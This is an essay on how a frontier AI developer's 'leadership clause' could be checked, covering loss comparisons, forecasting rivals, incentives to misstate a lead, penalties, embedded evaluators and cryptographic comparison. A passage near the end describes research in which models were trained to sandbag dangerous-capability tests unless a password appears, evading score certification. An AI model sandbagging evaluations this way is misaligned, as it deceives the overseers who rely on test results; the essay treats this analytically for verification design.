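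Loss also omits everything a model learns after pretraining. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning. Two developers could therefore tie on loss and be far apart in automated research. The broad capability indices also lack the break seen in OpenAI's loss data. METR has suggested that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output, but it presents this as a hypothesis and has reviewed it less thoroughly than its usual research (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

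Kaplan responded to Pachocki on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. It would be tempting to subtract one company's figure from the other's and call the result a lead, but that works only if both used the same text and the same units. The units differ because each developer has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose that two companies test their models on the same file of 1,000 characters:

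| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the file | 250 | 200 |
| Total loss over the file | 200 | 180 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Loss per character | 0.20 | 0.18 |

B's model predicts the file better, but its loss per token is higher because it splits the same text into fewer tokens. Dividing the total loss by characters instead of tokens solves the problem. OpenAI's chart may have the same flaw, since Mowshowitz mentions a concern that it does not correct for the company's switch to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o.

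The choice of text is harder to settle. Some code is more repetitive and easier to predict, and a model trained on a lot of code will do better on code without being better in general. Patel and Han (2026) were varying the training data in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, so they compared models by test scores instead of by loss on a fixed text, although that made their results noisier. OpenAI's test text also comes from inside the company, so rivals don't have it, and OpenAI's models may have learned the company's programming habits from similar files.

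Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* shows that models can be compared fairly when they are available. He measured the loss of 19 open-weight reasoning models on the same texts, all newer than the models' training data, in units that do not depend on the tokenizer. When he combined several sources of each kind of text, it made little difference whether he used code, web pages or miscellaneous text. A formula using only loss and release date accounted for 90% of the variation in the models' scores on Epoch's index. Among models with equal loss, later ones scored higher by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate at which the best open-weight models were improving. A checker who relied on loss alone would therefore miss a good deal of progress.

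To use loss in a leadership clause, the developers could send a neutral party their models' predictions on a secret, recently written set of texts. This would give a fair ranking of their pretraining, including that of unreleased models. But a developer could cheat by making its model's loss look worse without making the model less useful. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite loss but could be arbitrarily capable.

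### Forecasting a rival's next model

Whether a competitor "will soon develop" a highly capable model depends on training runs that have not finished and may not have started, so even a complete list of every developer's present models would not settle it. The largest runs last three to four months by outside estimates, according to gw. If "soon" means three months, a model that will arrive in time is probably already in training, and the rival's staff know roughly how it is going. Over a year, the answer may depend on a run that nobody has planned yet, and even the rival can only guess.

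The usual way to forecast capabilities is to extend a trend. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) describes two versions. One predicts a test score directly from the release date or the amount of training computation. The other first predicts a general measure of capability, then converts it into a test score using an S-shaped curve. A forecast based on release dates doesn't account for the time a developer holds a model before releasing it. If the trend shows a rival's released models reaching the threshold in September, and the rival holds models for three months, it will have a model at the threshold in June.

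A single company's past trend has been a poor guide to its next models. The pseudonymous commentator nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's rate of improvement on Epoch's index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Extending Anthropic's own trend in mid-2025 would therefore have underestimated its next models, and applying OpenAI's trend to Anthropic in 2024 would have overestimated them. Whether a trend appears to break at all can also depend on the test. Three of the four measures that Epoch AI examined accelerated, but a single straight line was the best fit for the fourth, perhaps because that test allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

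Two reasonable forecasts based on OpenAI's loss figures can differ by more than two years. The company expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the rate since February, but two years and nine months at the earlier rate. A rival that accepts gw's explanation would expect something in between.

Nobody seems to have published a scored record of forecasts about when particular companies' unfinished models would reach a given level. Such forecasts are hard to score because the date a model reaches the level stays secret. When a rival releases a model in October, outsiders learn that it reached the level by October, but not whether it had already done so in May. They therefore can't tell whether a forecast of "not before July" was right.

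A checker who has to give a number anyway can break the question into parts. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a rival has a large enough run under way, a 60% chance that the run finishes in time and works, and a 50% chance that the resulting model crosses the automated-research threshold. Multiplying these gives 21%. If each guess is 20 percentage points too high, the true figure is 6%, and if each is 20 points too low, it is 50%. Now suppose there are four such rivals, whose chances are independent. If Anthropic's rule requires 90% confidence, it imposes no duty to delay anywhere in that range. Under the reversed burden of proof, the duty applies at 6% and 21% but not at 50%, so modest errors in three guesses about a rival's private plans could determine whether a developer has to delay.

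## Why a developer would misstate its position

Whether Anthropic's policy obliges it to delay depends on Anthropic's own estimates of its rivals. If it concludes that no rival is close, it may have to hold back better models for months; otherwise it can carry on. A developer under such a policy gains by appearing level with its rivals, whatever its real position.

Williams and Freund report that Anthropic has made a similar argument about its own earlier rules, which it said discouraged it from declaring that it had crossed a threshold. Under the new policy, the duty applies only if Anthropic makes two findings, one about its own models and one about its rivals' models, so the company can avoid the duty by failing to make one of them.

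### Lies and convenient readings

A company would be lying if it announced that a rival was close when its own analysis showed a clear lead. The analysts who made the estimate and the executives who read it would know, and any of them could object or talk to a journalist. At Anthropic, staff with regular clearance also see the unredacted Risk Reports and can report suspected violations anonymously, according to Williams and Freund.

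Choosing the convenient reading of unclear evidence is much easier than lying, because nobody has to keep a secret. Suppose a company's analysts honestly disagree about the chance that no rival is close, and their estimates range from 60% to 95% depending on what they assume about internal models they have never seen. If the duty applies only at 90% confidence, an executive who finds the 60% estimate more persuasive has released the company from it without saying anything false. This is more likely than a lie, because the evidence about rivals is unclear and Anthropic's clause resolves doubt in the company's favor.

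People can also favor the convenient interpretation without noticing. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) tested this with pairs of students, who read the same file on a motorcyclist's claim for $100,000 in damages and then negotiated a settlement as plaintiff and defendant. Each student also privately guessed what a judge had awarded, with a small bonus for accuracy. When students knew their side before reading the file, the plaintiffs' guesses averaged about $18,600 more than the defendants', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their side only after reading, the gap was about $6,900 and 6% of pairs failed to settle.

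The students had nothing to gain by distorting a private guess, so the bias probably arose as they read. A company could reduce this bias by choosing its measures and deciding how to treat missing evidence before it sees any results. The comparison is imperfect because some employees of a safety-minded company would welcome a delay and may be biased in the opposite direction, though they are not necessarily the people who decide.

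A developer's estimate of its position depends on how hard it looks for evidence as well as how it interprets that evidence. A developer that tests its own model halfheartedly will record lower scores, and one that searches hard for signs of its rivals' progress will find more of them.

### The ratchet effect

Soviet factories that beat their production targets tended to get higher targets the next year, so their managers learned to hold back. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, worked out how strong it is when managers earn a bonus for each unit above the target and the planner adds a fixed fraction of any excess to the next target. Managers value later bonuses less than present ones, at a yearly discount rate r. If the fraction is λ, the manager's real reward for an extra unit is:

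> real reward = bonus × r ÷ (r + λ)

With a discount rate of 10% and a fraction of 30%, the reward is 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or a quarter of the bonus. The manager collects the whole bonus this year but loses three-quarters of its value through harder targets later.

Weitzman's planner follows a fixed rule. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) instead studies a planner who learns from what a firm does and cannot promise to ignore it. If an efficient firm performs well in the first period, it reveals its efficiency, and the planner then demands more. The planner can persuade the firm to reveal its efficiency only by compensating it in advance for these higher demands, and sometimes does better to let efficient and inefficient firms behave alike. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) shows that if a firm's efficiency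 can take any value in a continuous range, no first-period contract will make every firm reveal its efficiency.

If a developer admits to a six-month lead, regulators and critics may base later demands on that figure. They could promise not to, but a new government or board would not have to keep the promise.

Unlike a Soviet factory manager, who could not rewrite the plan, Anthropic writes its own policy and has revised it several times. It could therefore openly relax its duty to delay instead of hiding its ability. The duty also differs from a factory's target, which rises gradually. It applies in full as soon as both conditions hold, like a law that applies only to companies above a certain size.

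### Behavior at legal thresholds

French labor law imposes many extra obligations on firms once they reach 50 employees, such as those on staff representation. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) measured the effect in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, using records of French firms from 1995 to 2007. The number of firms should fall smoothly as size increases, but they found too many firms just below 50 employees and too few just above. They estimated from this distortion that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labor. A halt to AI development would cost a developer far more.

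In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees?* (2022), Askenazy, Breda and colleagues compared the headcounts that firms declared for tax with counts based on payroll records. The cluster of firms just below 50 employees was much weaker in the payroll records, which suggests that many firms had undercounted their staff instead of hiring fewer. Someone checking a leadership clause should likewise ask for the developer's raw test logs as well as its summary of them.

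The French researchers could study thousands of firms, so they could see a cluster even when nobody could prove that a particular firm had cheated. An AI evaluator has fewer than a dozen frontier developers to study, which is too few to reveal a cluster. The French firms also knew how many people they employed, whereas a developer may lack the facts it needs to tell whether it is ahead.

The World Trade Organization offers a closer parallel to a claim about relative position. Its members decide for themselves whether they are developing countries, and about two-thirds say they are. The status can bring longer deadlines and lighter obligations. Other members may object when a country uses a particular concession, but there is no agreed definition of a developing country to judge it against. South Korea kept claiming the status long after it had become rich. In 2019, under pressure from the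 United States, it said it would not seek the status's benefits in future negotiations. China said the same in 2025, while still calling itself a developing country.

Neither country had to falsify anything, because the WTO had left the term undefined, just as Anthropic's policy leaves "significant lead" undefined. Outside pressure had some effect, but it took many years, and a lead in AI may last only months. The pressure also relied on public national income figures, and nobody publishes equivalent figures for AI companies' internal models. An AI company can also gain a lot by exaggerating its lead, whereas there is little benefit to a country in overstating its wealth.

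### What developers tell investors and customers

A reputation for leading can help a developer gain a lead. Customers want the best model, many researchers want to work where the best models are, and investors pay more for a company they expect to win. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) reported in June that whichever of the two companies went public first would gain an advantage in securing chips, data centers and talent.

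A claim to lead could raise a developer's valuation by billions of dollars. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion in June, so a remark that raised it by 1% would add almost $10 billion. But investors who understand the leadership clause might not reward every such claim, because a company that says it is a year ahead in automated research also implies that it may have to stop.

Companies can avoid the difficulty by boasting about their products. In November 2025, Anthropic called Claude Opus 4.5 "the best model in the world for coding, agents, and computer use" when announcing it. A few months earlier, xAI called Grok 4 "the most intelligent model in the world". A company can have the best product on the market while a rival is only a week behind, so neither boast contradicts a safety report that finds no significant lead.

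Commercial success is another kind of lead. Amodei told Fortune in December 2025 that Anthropic's revenue might well pass OpenAI's within a year. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) gave Anthropic "pole position" in June, largely because it had focused early on business customers, but warned that its lead could be fleeting. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the following quarter, even though, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the practical quality of its models compared poorly with its rivals' for a time that quarter.

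Anthropic's share prospectus is more careful than a product announcement. Companies list whatever might go wrong in a prospectus, because investors find it harder to sue over a disclosed risk. Anthropic is frank about its own capability. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes its statement that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly perform its research. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the first amendment, filed on November 2, added that the company "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of dramatic acceleration.

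Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in "closing the loop", or having its AI systems improve their own successors. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down alone, and thinks the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

All this fits the company's safety documents reasonably well. METR had found it plausible that models from July had crossed an early warning threshold, and the policy's introduction argues that a developer which stops alone falls behind. But the agreement between the prospectus and the policy about rivals is weak evidence that they are close, because Anthropic benefits from stressing the competition in both documents. Doing so in the prospectus protects it from lawsuits, and doing so under the policy keeps the duty to delay from applying. Regulators have not checked the claims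 either. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulatory body has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus.

A statement deserves more weight when it costs the company something to make it:

| Statement | Audience | What the developer gains | Weight as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We are ahead" | Customers and investors | Sales and a higher valuation | Low |
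| "We are ahead" | Readers of a safety report | Little, and it may have to delay | High |
| "Our rivals are close" | Readers of a safety report | Freedom to continue | Low |
| "Our rivals are close" | Investors, in a list of risks | Some protection from lawsuits | Low |
| "A rival's product is better" | Customers | Little, and it may lose sales | High |

A leader that wants to look level with its rivals can also use their exaggerations. If xAI tells customers that its model is the most intelligent in the world, Anthropic can cite the claim as evidence that it is not alone at the frontier. Anthropic could likewise cite OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's computing power, which OpenAI had a motive to make low.

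### When silence counts against the developer

A regulator can sometimes get companies to reveal what they know without forcing them. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) both make this argument about sellers who know more than their customers. If customers assume the worst about a seller who says nothing, every seller with something better to report will report it.

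Under a leadership clause, a developer benefits from showing that its lead is small. Suppose an assessor thinks a developer's lead is equally likely to be anything from zero to 12 months, and the developer can prove the true figure. If the developer says nothing, the assessor at first assumes the average, six months. Any developer with a shorter lead will then prove it. The assessor now infers that a silent developer has a lead of six to 12 months, nine on average, so developers with leads of up to nine months also prove theirs. This continues until only a developer with the full 12-month lead has no reason to speak.

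Anthropic's clause creates no such pressure to disclose, because a developer has no duty to delay when evidence is missing. A developer with a year's lead and one with no lead can both stay silent. Silence would disadvantage a developer only if the burden of proof were reversed, as it is for a company that wants to rebut the EU's presumption about large models.

The argument also requires that the developer can prove its case. It can show an assessor what a given model can do, but to show that it has no better model, it has to open the whole company to inspection. Its rivals hold the other half of the evidence, and they may prefer to say nothing and let the leader stop.

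A developer could also avoid disclosing that it is ahead by pleading ignorance. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) showed that when a company might not have the relevant information, one with bad news can stay silent and pass for uninformed. A developer could exploit this by never studying its rivals. A clause can remove this excuse by requiring the developer to estimate its position, with reasons, on a fixed date.

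Disclosure can also harm the developer that makes it. Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) showed that in such cases, silence may mean only that the news was not good enough to outweigh the harm. When Anthropic redacted METR's October assessment, for example, it said that the details could speed up other developers. Confidential disclosure to an assessor would remove most of that harm and leave developers little excuse for withholding information.

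Finally, the audience has to be suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* One player saw a secret number and could either report it truthfully or stay silent, and the other player then guessed it. The first player earned more when the guess was higher, and the second when it was more accurate. Players tended to report high numbers and hide low ones, but many guessers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they repeatedly learned how their guesses had turned out. A board that rules on a leadership clause once or twice will get little such feedback, so the clause should state how to interpret a developer's silence.

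### What a false statement would cost

Penalties could deter a false statement if they were large enough. Suppose that a developer gains G by hiding its lead, and that the chance of detection is p. If detection takes away the gain and adds a penalty F, the developer expects to lose by lying only when p × F is greater than (1 − p) × G, or:

> F > G × (1 − p) ÷ p

To deter a misstatement that has a 25% chance of being detected, the penalty must exceed 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 times the gain if the developer loses the gain when caught. If it keeps the gain, the penalty must exceed four times the gain. The second case may be more realistic, because a regulator who discovers the truth a year later cannot take back the months of progress.

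Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how much a developer could gain by avoiding a delay. Rijo reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.0 billion in the third. If a delay had kept revenue at the second quarter's level, Anthropic would have lost $5.4 billion in revenue over three months. That figure may be too high for one quarter, because some of the growth would have come without new models, but it leaves out later revenue from customers who would have switched to a rival for good.

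Much of the lost revenue would also have been lost profit. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, notes that usage-based sales brought in 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year, and that much of its revenue comes without long-term commitments from customers. Anthropic's contracts for computing power can oblige it to pay for years, even for capacity it does not use, and these commitments and leases total about $895 billion.

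A penalty would have to exceed $16.2 billion to deter a gain of $5.4 billion at a 25% chance of detection. California's SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how they manage it, or their compliance with the safety framework they must publish, but it allows a penalty of at most $1 million per violation. A prosecutor would need more than 16,000 violations to reach $16.2 billion. At the same chance of detection, a single maximum fine would deter only gains below about $333,000. Anthropic took in that much every three minutes in the third quarter.

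SB 53 may not cover a false claim that the leadership clause does not apply. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, so the claim might concern a voluntary policy rather than the legally required framework. The state could still argue that the claim was misleading about how Anthropic manages catastrophic risk. The law also exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a developer that reads unclear evidence in its own favor would usually be protected.

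Securities law can impose larger costs, but mainly for overstatement. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a materially false prospectus and recover up to the amount their shares fell below the offering price. If a company sold $50 billion of shares and they fell by 10%, it could owe up to $5 billion. If the company had understated its lead, its shares would be more likely to rise when the truth came out, leaving those buyers with no loss to recover. Shareholders who sold too cheaply could sue under a different rule, as they did in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) after a company falsely denied that it was holding merger talks.

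The wording of the claim also affects how easily investors can challenge it. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a prospectus is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong, though it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. "We do not believe we have a significant lead" is an opinion, so to challenge it, investors would need evidence of what the company knew, such as an internal estimate it had ignored.

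Penalties for false claims about AI have sometimes been small. In 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a combined $400,000 for misstating how they used AI. Both were small firms that had exaggerated their use of it, so the cases are weak evidence of what a large developer would pay for understating its position. Executives can personally face up to five years in prison for a willful false statement in a registration statement, but a prosecutor has to prove that it was willful.

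The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide annual turnover comes closer to the right size. On Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, it would be about $1 billion. It applies to breaches of the EU AI Act, including misleading answers to the Commission's formal requests for information, but not to broken voluntary promises. Even if it did, the chance of detection would have to be above about 84% to deter a developer that stood to gain $5.4 billion.

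Damage to a company's reputation could cost it more than any of these fines. At Anthropic's June valuation, a 1.7% fall would be more than $16.2 billion. Staff and customers might well leave a company that had lied about safety, but shareholders might forgive one that had avoided an expensive delay. Better detection is a more dependable deterrent. Raising the chance of detection from 25% to 75% would reduce the necessary penalty from $16.2 billion to $1.8 billion.

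## Who can check, and with what access

A lead is a comparison between developers, so nobody can establish one by examining a single developer. Suppose an outsider can place each of two developers on a timeline of capability to within four months either way. If the errors are independent, the uncertainty in the gap between the developers is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 months. If developer A opens its records and the outsider can place it to within half a month, the uncertainty falls only to √(0.5² + 4²), or about four months. If developer B also opens its records and the outsider can place it just as precisely, the uncertainty falls to about three weeks.

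An assessor with access only to Anthropic can still check whether the company's model is highly capable, which is half of what the leadership clause requires. The assessor can also compare its analysts' private estimates of rivals with what the company publishes. This makes it harder for the company to hide an inconvenient estimate, but it doesn't show whether the estimate is right.

### What each checker sees

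| Checker | What they see | What they may publish | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anthropic's full Risk Reports and internal comments on them | Little in practice, since the company publishes the reports | Anthropic |
| Outside reviewer of a Risk Report | A nearly unredacted report, plus answers to questions | A review that leaves out confidential information | Depends on the reviewer |
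| Embedded evaluator | One company's internal tools, records and staff | Conclusions, with details the company can redact | Depends on the evaluator |
| Government institute | Models that several companies submit, and possibly intelligence on foreign developers | Test results, within agreements and secrecy rules | Taxpayers |
| One evaluator with access to several companies | Internal evidence from each | Combined findings, within each company's terms | Donors, or all the companies jointly |

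Anthropic's board members can demand almost any internal document from the company but none from OpenAI or Google. Most of what they hear about rivals comes from the managers whose judgment they are supposed to check.

Government institutes can see more. CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 for access to major new models before and after release, and the UK AI Security Institute has tested models from both. A government may also be the only checker with secret information about a foreign state's laboratory. But the companies cooperate voluntarily and choose which models to submit. A government that wants its own country's companies to win is also not a neutral judge of whether one of them should stop.

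The EU's AI Office is the only checker in the table that can demand information from every provider of general-purpose models on the European market, so it could gather evidence about several developers at once. Its powers are weaker for a model that a company never sells, and the law doesn't require it to work out who leads.

### The channels in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's policy requires a written comparison with rivals only when the company justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own systems add little to a high industry-wide risk. This competitive landscape analysis must cover Anthropic's current and future models. The company must also explain how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

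The leadership clause has no such requirement of its own. If Anthropic decides that it lacks clear evidence of a lead and that the industry-wide risk is not high, it doesn't have to publish any analysis of its rivals. When the analysis is required, it covers only what Anthropic knows, so it can be short if Anthropic hasn't studied its rivals. Anthropic can also redact parts of it to protect trade secrets or honor contracts, but must disclose that it has done so.

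Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report and then send it to the board and the Trust. The board and the Trust have to approve it themselves only when the comparison with rivals plays a major role. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of any section, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval to choose the reviewer. A trustee who doubts the company's claims about its rivals could use this power to have that section reviewed by someone who has worked inside several companies.

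Anthropic must obtain outside review only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the redactions would prevent readers of the public version from judging its conclusions. The reviewing organization, the people who do the review, and their superiors cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic sends the reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board and asks for public comments within 30 days. It hopes reviews will be finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, but has not promised this, so a review could arrive weeks after the decision.

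Reviewers do sometimes embarrass the company. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the automated research section of Anthropic's February Risk Report. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to show it. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a "no". METR based its own conclusion partly on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests. A reviewer of a claim about competitors would need outside evidence even more and would find it much harder to get.

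The terms of a review can also be restrictive. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It did neither, but if no review had appeared, readers could not have known whether Anthropic had blocked one.

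### How METR examined Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, published on November 5, went much deeper. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29 and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, mostly to analyze data.

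In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, METR lists what Anthropic provided: figures on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used in each area, test scores for internal models, the company's own estimates of how much AI was helping, and forecasts for a future model. A checker applying the leadership clause would want nearly all of these. The forecasts are directly relevant to whether Anthropic "will imminently develop" a highly capable model.

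METR also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). That date is a good substitute for the completion date, which outsiders almost never get. With the same dates from OpenAI and Google, a checker could largely remove the distortion caused by developers taking different amounts of time to release a finished model.

Anthropic could refuse individual requests from METR. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance, so it relied on Anthropic's test scores. It controlled its own methods and conclusions but could publish only the evidence Anthropic allowed.

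Anthropic's redactions, meant to keep rivals from speeding up, covered most of the key evidence. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. According to Mowshowitz, the redacted material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks in research. Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

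Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details. As the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, he also interprets the leadership clause.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. A method that doubles one company's pace would be very valuable to a trailing rival, and publishing it might shorten the lead the assessment was helping to measure. That justifies keeping the details from competitors, but not from the Trust or a regulator. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company, which could put the full evidence before people who do not build AI models.

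### Embedded evaluators and the White House Accord

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access like an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to the arrangement and called on governments to require it of other frontier companies. He wanted the evaluators to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

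The US Federal Reserve supervises many banks and gives the large ones the same stress test, which calculates how much each would lose in an imagined recession. It can compare the results because it sets the scenario and collects the data from all of them. An evaluator at a single AI company, like a supervisor who has seen only one bank, has no results from the others to compare.

Anthropic began to carry out the plan in October. It gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, but kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic has no veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). This is an improvement on the terms Jurkovic and colleagues had. In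 November, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators as one of five elements of a federal AI law.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic wants evaluators to be expert and independent, and says they should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Evaluators can have other conflicts of interest, however. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group to help companies adopt Claude, so Accenture earns money when Anthropic's products sell. A nonprofit that takes no fee has a weaker conflict, but it may still hesitate to publish something that could make it lose access.

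OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia promised some outside assessment when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the one-page pact asks for checks at four levels, including assessors from outside the company and independent supervision by its board. President Trump called the pact "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court. The pact also mentions possible future laws or regulations.

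The Accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) argues that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigor. Her firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the objection is sound because a company could hire the firm that designed its safeguards to evaluate them, or leave the largest risks out of the evaluator's instructions.

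Even a rigorous assessment under the Accord would not establish which developer leads. As Desai describes it, the outside assessors judge whether a developer's safeguards work, which they can do without knowing anything about its rivals. Anthropic's clause also covers every competitor, but none of the Accord's six signatories is Chinese.

Evaluators also need a precise claim to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies rarely make standardized claims about risk that someone could clearly confirm or refute. She was writing about losing control of AI, but her objection applies equally to the claim "we do not have a significant lead". Even an embedded evaluator with complete access could not verify that claim until someone decided how many months are significant.

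### How a joint comparison could work

Developers could settle the matter by letting one neutral party test all their best models, including internal ones. No group of frontier developers has done this for automated research. It might work as follows:

1. The neutral party writes a set of research tasks and keeps them secret. Before anyone sees a result, the developers agree on a passing score, the margin that counts as significant and how to treat missing evidence.
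2. Each developer names its most capable model, finished or not, and a senior officer signs the declaration. An embedded evaluator looks through the training and usage records for a better one.
3. The neutral party tests every model with its safeguards off and with equal effort: the same computing budget, the same time limit, and the same number of staff hours spent on finding good settings.
4. It also tests older versions from each developer, which gives the results a time scale. If A's current model scores 72 and B's scores 60, and A's version from six months ago also scored 60, B is about six months behind at A's past pace. B's own older versions show whether B is moving faster than that.
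5. The neutral party publishes only an order or a broad band, such as "the leader is three to six months ahead", and deletes the scores once the period for appeals is over.

The declarations in the second step are the weakest part, because both the leader, A, and its closest rival, B, would benefit from a low score. A could avoid a delay by appearing to have no lead, and B could gain time to catch up by making A appear to have one, since A would then have to delay. Companies usually want to do well on tests because customers see the results, but keeping the scores secret removes that incentive. The neutral party would therefore have to look for the best settings itself and treat every score as a minimum.

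The party running the comparison can also choose how much to reveal. A full ranking of four developers reveals a good deal, because 24 orders are possible. The least the party could publish is a yes or no on whether one developer's duty applies. But a company that can keep asking about different margins could use even yes-or-no answers to estimate the gap. If the gap could be anything up to 32 months, five well-chosen questions ("Is it more than 16?", then 8 or 24, and so on) would narrow it to a single month. The rules should therefore fix one margin and a schedule in advance.

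### Comparing secrets without revealing them

Cryptographers have a way to compare scores without the neutral party learning them. In *Protocols for Secure Computations*, Yao (1982) asked how two millionaires could find out who is richer without either disclosing their wealth. His solution uses encryption, but the idea can be explained with locked boxes.

Suppose A and B each have a capability level from 1 to 5, and they want to know whether A leads by at least two levels. A is at level 4. It numbers five boxes from 1 to 5 and puts in each the correct answer for a rival at that level, so boxes 1 and 2 contain "yes" and boxes 3, 4 and 5 contain "no". B is at level 2, so it opens box 2 in private, reads "yes" and destroys the others unopened. B then tells A the answer. B has learned only that A is at level 4 or 5, and A has learned only that B is at level 1 or 2. In the encrypted version, B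 can decode only one entry, and A cannot tell which one B chose.

The method hides the companies' levels but doesn't verify them. If B were really at level 3, the honest answer would be "no", but B could open box 2, announce "yes" and oblige A to delay. A could also cheat by filling the boxes as though it were at level 3. Only box 1 would then contain "yes", so if B were at level 2, it would read "no" and A would avoid having to delay. More elaborate protocols can stop B from misreporting what it read, but they don't verify the levels either.

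Other techniques can stop a developer from making up a test score. The developer can publish a fingerprint of its model's weights, a short code that would change if anyone altered the model. Special hardware can then certify that a model with this fingerprint earned a given score on a given set of questions. The certificate would not show that the developer has no better model, or that the tested model did its best. Van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *AI Sandbagging*, trained models to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge unless the prompt contained a password, while performing normally on other tests. Hardware could accurately certify such a model's low score, but the score would understate what the model can do. Someone with access to the developer's training records would have a much better chance of noticing that the model had been trained this way.

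### Trials so far

Small trials suggest that checking is technically feasible. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, has described a pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that used a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents even its operator cannot read. One party supplied the model and another the test questions, and only the results left the enclave. The partners used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, instead of a valuable one. A real comparison of automated research would be far harder, because the models would need to run long experiments inside the enclave with many tools and a great deal of computing power.

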